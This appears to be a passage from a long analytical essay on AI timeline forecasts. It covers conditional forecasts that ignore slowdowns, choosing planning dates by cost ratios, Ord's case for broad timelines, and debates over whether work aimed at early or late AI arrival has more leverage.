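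*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that evaluators select clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them right or wrong, while real work is messier. This affects every forecast built on benchmarks, and blending several benchmark trends doesn't help if they all share this bias. The AI Futures Project judges its own extrapolation by the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. It still runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, accepting that the model is more likely to diverge from reality in later years.

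A forecaster can allow for a possibility that the model leaves out by reserving some probability for it, as Cotra did for larger requirements. If a forecaster reserves 20% for the model being wrong in a way that delays arrival past every date of interest, the new 10th percentile date is the model's 12.5th, and the new median is the model's 62.5th. The new forecast has no 90th percentile date within the model's range, because its cumulative probability stops at 80%. The long tail then depends entirely on the size of the reserve, which the model does not provide. Errors that would make arrival earlier need a separate adjustment. Halstead also capped the time from the AC to AI that matches top experts at almost everything, because the model ignores AI that improves hardware. He drew the cap at random from two, five or ten years or no limit.

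Another commenter on the AI 2027 model rejected single medians altogether. The commenter argued that forecasters who can't give any reason to prefer 40 to 50 for an input should keep both values and report a range of probabilities, because they get little feedback on events this unusual and their intuitions can't support a precise median. The reply was that this would apply to any unprecedented event, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. The proposal does allow some claims, since the commenter was willing to call a 2060 median unreasonable. It would mostly change how people present a result like the table above, where three colleagues using the same model put the chance of arrival after 2050 anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10%.

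### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The largest omission, government intervention and similar delays, is deliberate. In August, Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts would from then on be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but the forecasters had hardly thought about them, and some had been assuming there would be none. They decided that a conditional forecast was more informative than a guess at how likely each degree of slowdown was.

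Leaving slowdowns out makes their curves easier to interpret, but the curves then give only the chance of arrival if no slowdown happens. A slowdown can only delay arrival, so if the technical part is right, the real-world chance of arrival by any date is at most that high. The change also makes the December and August forecasts harder to compare, because it could account for part of the fifteen-year move in Lifland's 90th percentile date.

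The table adds some possible interventions to the baseline of the invented example. The probabilities are invented too.

| What might happen | Chance by January 2030 | Median | Chance after January 2060, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10.6% | 2044 | 15.9% |
| 30% chance of a five-year halt from January 2029 | 9.4% | 2045 | 18.5% |
| 10% chance of a permanent stop from January 2029 | 10.2% | 2045 | 23.6% |
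| 30% chance of regulation that halves growth from January 2028 | 9.4% | 2048 | 30.5% |

A temporary halt, such as an agreed pause or a war that cuts off chip deliveries until manufacturers build new factories, has modest effects across the whole forecast. Lasting restrictions mostly change the long tail. Even a one in ten chance of a permanent stop raises the probability in that tail by half, but it changes the probability of arrival by 2030 by less than half a percentage point.

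In current near-term forecasts, the same events can affect the median. If all progress stopped in January 2028 and resumed where it left off five years later, none of the three 10th percentile dates published in August would change, and neither would Kokotajlo's median of November 2027. Halstead's and Lifland's medians would be five years later, as would all three 90th percentile dates. If the pause had only a 50% chance of happening, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile date would still move from April 2030 to some time after January 2033.

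These examples treat a slowdown as unrelated to how fast AI is advancing, which is probably wrong. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause in November because they had moved their dates so much earlier. If governments and companies act only when progress is alarming, slowdowns will mainly affect the fast runs. Suppose half of the pre-2030 arrivals in the invented baseline come five years later. The chance by 2030 halves, to 5.3%, while the median and the chance after 2060 do not change. The near-term tail of a conditional forecast may therefore overstate the real chance of early arrival by more than the first table suggests.

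*Quickly, There’s No Time* also treats collective action as something that would lengthen timelines. According to the article, without such action it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. The project's published curves include that possibility, but no estimate of whether anyone will decide to slow down.

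## Which number a decision should use

Planners tend to treat a forecast's median as the date to plan for. A reader of Cotra's draft report objected that anyone who aimed to have protective measures ready by the median date would have a 50% chance of being too late. He suggested using the date by which there is a 10% chance of TAI instead. Cotra agreed that the full distribution was very valuable, though she thought medians mattered too, and put the 10% date somewhere between 2031 and 2036. Her median was 2050, so the two dates were 14 to 19 years apart.

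Whether a planner should use the median or a tail date depends on what they lose if the date turns out to be too early or too late, and some decisions don't need a date at all.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI arrives, such as an agency that can test new systems, and must choose a date d for it to be ready. If AI arrives after d, the agency sits idle until then, at a cost of E per year. If AI arrives before d, the country goes without the agency until d, which does harm valued at L per year.

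Let F(d) now stand for the chance that AI arrives by date d. Putting off the readiness date by a short time saves money at the rate E if AI has not arrived, which has probability 1 − F(d). It adds to the damage at the rate L if AI has arrived, which has probability F(d). The best date is where the two balance:

E × (1 − F(d)) = L × F(d), and so F(d) = E/(E + L).

The median is the right date to plan for only if being a year late is as bad as being a year early. If being a year late is nine times as bad, the right date is the 10th percentile. The same arithmetic applies to the newsvendor problem in economics, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

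The table applies the rule to the invented forecast with a median of January 2044.

| Cost of a year late, relative to a year early | Percentile to plan for | Years from January 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75th | 27.8 | late 2054 |
| Equal | 50th | 17 | January 2044 |
| 2 times | 33rd | 10.1 | early 2037 |
| 3 times | 25th | 6.2 | early 2033 |
| 9 times | 10th | 2.9 | late 2029 |
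| 19 times | 5th | 1.4 | mid-2028 |

A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often enough. Raising the ratio from one to three moves the planning date almost eleven years earlier, but raising it from three to nine moves it only about three years more. With a ratio of nine, planning for the median, 2044, has nearly three times the expected cost of planning for late 2029. When the two costs are equal, planning for late 2029 instead of 2044 raises the expected cost by only about 45%.

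The rule assumes that each extra year of lateness does the same damage. For some safeguards, most of the damage comes from being unprepared on the day AI arrives, and the number of years hardly matters. If that one-off loss is K, waiting another year saves E but adds an expected loss of K times the chance that AI arrives during that year, given that it has not arrived yet. Waiting is worthwhile as long as that chance is below E/K.

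In the invented forecast, the yearly chance climbs from 1.4% at the start of 2027 to nearly 10% just before supply slows in January 2032. It then drops to 2.4% and doesn't return to 5% until 2044. The best date is spring 2041 if K equals 23 years of early-readiness costs, but spring 2029 if K equals 25 years. A small change in K can therefore determine whether a planner should get ready before the dangerous years or accept the risk and prepare for the next rise. This can happen with any forecast in which the yearly chance rises early and then falls for a while, and no fixed percentile gives the best date.

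Sometimes a decision-maker can't be ready by the best date. Kokotajlo published his forecast in August 2026, and his 10th percentile date for the AC is January 2027. No government could set up an agency from scratch that fast. The best plan is then to get ready as soon as possible, whether the target percentile was the 5th or the 15th.

### Projects that take years to pay off

A government can choose when to have its agency ready, but someone starting a five-year project can't do much about its length. She needs the chance that AI has not arrived when the project delivers its value, which is 1 − F(5 years). In the invented forecast this is 77%, so she should multiply the project's value by 0.77. An alternative that delivers its value almost at once is better only if it is worth more than 77% as much as the project.

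Treating the median as a deadline gives much cruder results than using the chance that a project will finish in time. A five-year project gets full credit if the median is six years away and none if it is four years away, although its chance of finishing in time may differ only slightly between the two cases.

Disagreement between forecasts affects the chance of finishing a project in time much less than it affects the chance of early arrival. In her 2020 report, Cotra gave conservative, best-guess and aggressive versions of her forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2%, 18% and 45% in the three versions, with medians of 2090, 2050 and 2040. A project that finishes in 2036, and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first, keeps 98%, 82% or 55% of its expected value, a difference of less than a factor of two. Somebody deciding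 whether to prepare for arrival by 2036 would use the 2%, 18% or 45% directly, and these differ by a factor of more than twenty.

Some projects, such as building an organisation or training a researcher, produce value every year until AI arrives. Their value depends on the expected number of useful years, which is the area under the curve 1 − F(t) from the date they start producing. In the invented forecast, an organisation that starts producing immediately has an expected 18.6 useful years, and one that needs five years to start has 14.1. Nearly half of those 14.1 years fall after the median date, so the long tail matters far more for these projects than for a book or a single law.

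### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines, and should instead adopt a wide distribution and make plans that take all of it seriously. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He puts the median at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

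Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people keep disagreeing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. To make a narrow forecast, you have to believe that the people who disagree with you almost never see things more clearly than you do, but Ord argues that among equals they do so about half the time.

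Part of this disagreement arises because Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different milestones. The milestones Ord gives as examples may also be reached at different times. A LessWrong reader of *Broad Timelines* found it plausible that AI able to take over would come years after AI that makes half of all people unemployable. Ord agreed that this was possible and that his thresholds were vague. He kept them because he wanted the date by which work on AI must have had its effect, and a precise milestone such as automating 99% of remote jobs would need a further forecast to link it to that date. This is a fair defence, but it means that some of the width in a combined forecast comes from definitions, and more evidence about AI would not remove it.

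Deferring to other people's views also doesn't determine which tail of a forecast should grow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that doing so makes his distribution a bit wider and its median correspondingly later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival.

Ord points out that individual forecasters are unsure too. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

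This evidence is weaker than it was in March, when Ord wrote. Kokotajlo's August interval for the AC covers a little over three years. The AC is an easier milestone, so the two intervals are not directly comparable, but a forecaster's distribution can narrow quickly when the milestone is close. Someone persuaded by recent evidence of fast progress can reasonably hold a narrower view than Ord's. Lifland's and Halstead's intervals for the AC are still decades wide.

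The next step in the argument concerns what a single number leaves out. Most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, when Kokotajlo's distribution has a tenth of its probability within about a year and a tenth beyond 25 years. Ord split the distribution by US presidential term:

| When AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
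| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who picked the most likely term and ignored the rest would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Different plans also depend on different outcomes. Lobbying the current administration about its own response to transformative AI is useful only in the first row. Helping a candidate into a junior office, hoping she will hold a senior one in the mid-2030s, is useful only in the last two rows, which have a combined probability of 37%.

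The cost-ratio rule also produces a single number, so the loss Ord describes comes from using the same number for every purpose. A percentile chosen for a stated decision is a good summary. Communicating a forecast is harder, and one reader told Ord that most of his friends would need an hour to follow a distribution. Another suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That gives listeners two points on the distribution, which is enough to keep most people from mistaking the forecast for a deadline.

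### Ord's book and what it assumes

Ord therefore concludes that governments and society should hedge against early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk should not give up on slow projects. For example, planning a book, finding a publisher, writing it and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

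Ord had earlier made the same point about research that AI might later take over, treating the chance of being overtaken as a discount on a project's value rather than a reason to rule it out. A 90% chance means a large, tenfold discount, but a person's best project can be many times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

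The 1 in 5 is Ord's estimate. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, which would halve the book's value if Ord's milestone came at the same time. Automated AI research should come first, so Greenblatt's discount on the book would be somewhat smaller. In a later interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allowed for a loss of 20% to 50% and said that a project with ten or a hundred times the impact would easily make up for it.

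His examples of slow projects that succeeded are his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009 that more than 10,000 people have since joined. Picking examples after they have succeeded makes slow projects look better than they are. Someone choosing a project now has to consider the chance that their organisation never grows or that few people read their book. But quick projects fail too, so this weakens his examples more than his argument.

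Ord also thinks people avoid slow projects for a bad reason. They imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before the work paid off, but that regret would not be evidence that the choice was wrong when they made it.

### Why early arrival may deserve more than its probability

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most of the available talent should still focus on short timelines. He based this on his probabilities (25% for fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five) and on *leverage*, which is how much a unit of work changes the outcome if AI arrives at a given date. He thinks leverage is higher for early dates because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the risk is greater, and the work has to fit a world close to today's. He adds that people think more clearly about a concrete, near situation.

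The argument from neglect has the clearest mathematics. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources r spent before the deadline, and one more unit of work adds something proportional to 1/r. Comparing AI that comes soon (within 20 years of 2015) with AI that comes later (in the five decades after that), he got

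v(soon)/v(later) = [p(soon)/p(later)] × [n(soon)/n(later)] × [r(later)/r(soon)],

where v is the value of extra work today, p is the probability of the scenario, and n measures how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives. The median estimates from a handful of his colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Soon was less than a quarter as likely as later, but work aimed at it was worth 3.3 times as much. The estimates varied so widely that combining the lowest answers gives a ratio of about 0.1 and combining the highest gives about 150.

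The same logarithmic assumption also shows how a group should divide its effort today. Let p be the probability of early arrival, and suppose that if AI comes late, other people will do m times as much work in the meantime as the group can do now. If the group puts a share x of its effort into the early case, the marginal values are equal when p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x + m), which gives

x = p × (1 + m).

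With a 20% chance of early arrival and no later help, 20% of today's effort should go to the early case. That share rises to 60% if later workers will do twice as much as today's workers, and to 100% if they will do four times as much. At Greenblatt's 50%, all of the effort should go to the early case even if later workers will do only as much as today's workers. This simple calculation assumes that the two cases are equally important and that work on one doesn't help the other.

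Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. If x = p × (1 + m) is roughly right, comparing their effort with the probabilities can't show whether he is right, because a field could be correct to spend 60% of its effort on a 20% scenario. Checking would require knowing m and the current split, and there seems to be no good estimate of either. A reader of Ord's essay thought the hedging was lopsided in any case, with a lot of work on alignment and almost none on how society would solve its other AI problems if AI came soon.

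### Slow growth as a counterweight

The formula ignores that much later work exists because somebody recruited, trained or funded people earlier. Cotton-Barratt's other model makes the extreme assumption that a 1% increase in the work done so far permanently raises the total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same whether AI comes soon or late, so the early case loses its advantage from neglect. The value of work on the early case relative to the later one is then the ratio of probabilities times the ratio of past work, 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and tentatively concluded that the early case deserved more attention than it was getting in 2015.

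Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources grow to 1.6 to 3.1 times their original size in five years. Multiplying by the 77% chance that AI has not arrived by then gives 1.2 to 2.4. In the invented forecast, someone choosing between working directly now and building capacity for five years should work directly only if today's work has at least 1.2 to 2.4 times the leverage of work done five years from now.

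Growth rates from a good period may not last. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that effective altruist funding grew 37% a year between 2015 and 2021, but still argues for spending more now. One of the two funders it names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022. Growth also helps less if everyone's resources grow together. With logarithmic returns, a group's leverage depends on its share of the total, which stays the same if governments and companies expand their safety work just as fast.

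### Whether riskier worlds reward more work

Greenblatt's claim about risk is less secure, as he notes. If takeover is more likely when AI comes early, there is more risk to remove, but a unit of work won't necessarily remove more of it. If a unit of work always shifts the log odds of a good outcome by the same amount, its effect on the probability is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of disaster, and is largest when q is 50%.

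| Chance of disaster if early | Chance of disaster if late | Which case rewards work more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | early, by 2.8 times |
| 95% | 50% | late, by 5.3 times |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why optimists and pessimists can reach opposite conclusions from the same timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney describes the view that people who think disaster unlikely should work on preventing the disasters that do happen, mostly in scenarios where AI arrives early, while people who expect disaster should concentrate on later scenarios, where there is still a chance of success. Delaney found the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger overall and suggested planning on about the 30th percentile. In the invented forecast, that is August 2035, which is the right date under the cost-ratio rule if being a year late is 2.3 times as bad as being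 a year early.

MacAskill and Taylor add a factor that Greenblatt's argument leaves out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Each of them estimated four probabilities for AI research becoming fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, given no takeover. These cover avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes of reflection or bargaining between value systems. Multiplying the four gives a relative value for the future:

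| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the ranking. The 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 one on her numbers and 54% more on MacAskill's, so work on the 2027 case has to remove that much more risk to be equally valuable. The main drawback of 2027 is the greater danger of a few people seizing power, and that of 2045 is the greater influence of authoritarian states. Taylor and MacAskill both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The estimates are too rough to choose a date, but an advantage of 30% to 50% is small compared with the tenfold ratio of resources in Cotton-Barratt's model.

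The timeline on which work has the most leverage depends on the kind of work. Researchers and policy experts who can act immediately probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI comes early, because talent will then be the scarce input. Funders probably have more leverage around 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover looks best on timelines of ten years or more, because a takeover is less likely to wipe out its benefits. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument based on this last kind of work, though he doubts that it should get a large share of the effort or that its leverage is higher on longer timelines.

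### Targeting and transfer

If AI arrives by 2028, the leading companies, the technology and the US president will probably be much the same as now. By 2035, on Ord's account, a market crash may have changed which companies lead, China may have its own chip industry, and unemployment may have changed the politics of AI. Research that depends on today's conditions could be useless by then.

But the advantage applies only to work that depends on such details. Training people or building an institution needs much less foresight. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed even about the direction of the effect, with estimates from 0.5 (today's work is less relevant to the early case) to 3. Also, if the current US administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI, as Delaney notes some people think, policy work has the least chance of succeeding if AI arrives early.

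Greenblatt also claims that work aimed at early arrival will still be useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival will be less useful if AI comes early. Switching is easier in the first case because late arrival leaves time for a new plan. Forethought agrees in part, because work on early scenarios builds a research community that can turn to other problems. But some work for late scenarios can't be postponed. Building a professional network or an international agreement may take fifteen years whenever it starts, so people who wait until the early danger has passed will have lost several years.

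Focusing on early dates can also do harm. One reader argued in reply to Greenblatt that Anthropic and others use imminent AI to justify reaching the frontier and then pushing it forward. Ord worries that people might compromise their values to please whoever holds power, and that they might lose credibility when the predicted year passes uneventfully. Cotton-Barratt raised the credibility problem in 2015 but thought people could guard against it. These concerns don't refute the transfer argument, but they mean the benefits depend on which early-focused work people do.

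### Leverage weights in a career decision

The newsletter Multiplier shows how these weights can change an answer. In its example, a woman is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take all of 2027 and 2028 and make her 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. If she uses the median TAI date, the end of 2033, as her deadline, the options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years without the degree. If she uses a full distribution of arrival dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

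Multiplier then replaces the date of TAI with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come after TAI. Greenblatt put roughly 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Relative to work in 2029–2036, work before 2029 gets three times the leverage and work after 2036 gets a third. Multiplied by leverage and rescaled to total 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

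If the shares up to 2036 measure what a worker without the degree achieves, the degree wins 63 to 60 before the leverage weights are applied and loses about 60 to 87 after. Multiplier concedes that the weights may be totally wrong, because they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But the degree loses with any weight above 1.2 on the years before 2029, far less than a factor of three. If the benefit lasted beyond 2036 and the later periods all had equal leverage, the weight would have to exceed about 2.3 for the degree to lose. How long an investment's benefit lasts can therefore matter as much as the leverage of the early years.

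A single person can only take the degree or skip it, but a community can do some of both. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* argues that a balanced portfolio has to divide resources among time-frames, because each calls for different work. Ord gives the example of a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start on earthworks that take years to build. He thinks each person can specialise, as long as someone is preparing for each plausible date. People already inside AI companies or key government offices should mostly prepare for the early dates, and students for the later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

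### Which inputs are worth arguing about

A planner who knows which summary she needs can ignore some disputes about the forecast. The table gives three summaries she might need instead of the median, with one input of the invented forecast changed at a time.

| Change to one input | 10th percentile (years from January 2027) | Chance AI has not arrived after 5 years | Expected useful years after the first 5 |
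|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.9 | 77% | 14.1 |
| Standard deviation of the requirement 5 OOMs, not 4 | 1.6 | 73% | 15.4 |
| Mean requirement 7 OOMs, not 8 | 1.9 | 69% | 11.2 |
| Early growth 1.3 OOMs a year, not 1 | 2.2 | 65% | 9.8 |
| Fast phase of 7 years, not 5 | 2.9 | 77% | 10.0 |
| Late growth 0.5 OOMs a year, not 0.25 | 2.9 | 77% | 7.0 |
| Ceiling of 10 OOMs on supply | 2.9 | 77% | no finite value |

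A government that needs its agency ready by the 10th percentile date should focus on the compute requirement, especially its low end, and on growth over the next few years. In Cotra's framework, the low end depends largely on the weight given to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which she doubled from 25% to 50% in her aggressive case. Whether AI spending can keep growing through the 2030s doesn't affect this government's decision.

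An author whose book will take five years to write should mostly care about early growth, because it changes her chance of finishing in time the most, from 77% to 65%. Even that change is modest, and her time would probably be better spent working out how good the book will be. The founder of a long-lived organisation should mostly care about late growth. Doubling it halves the useful years she can expect after the first five, and under a ceiling on supply the organisation's work might never run out of time. She needs a view on spending limits, whether algorithms keep improving, and the chance of a lasting ban, none of which affects the author.

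These priorities would change if a slowdown came sooner. If supply slowed in January 2029 instead of 2032, the 10th percentile date would move from late 2029 to mid-2032, and the author's chance of finishing in time would rise from 77% to 91%. The government and the author would then have as much reason as the founder to argue about when money or chips will run out.
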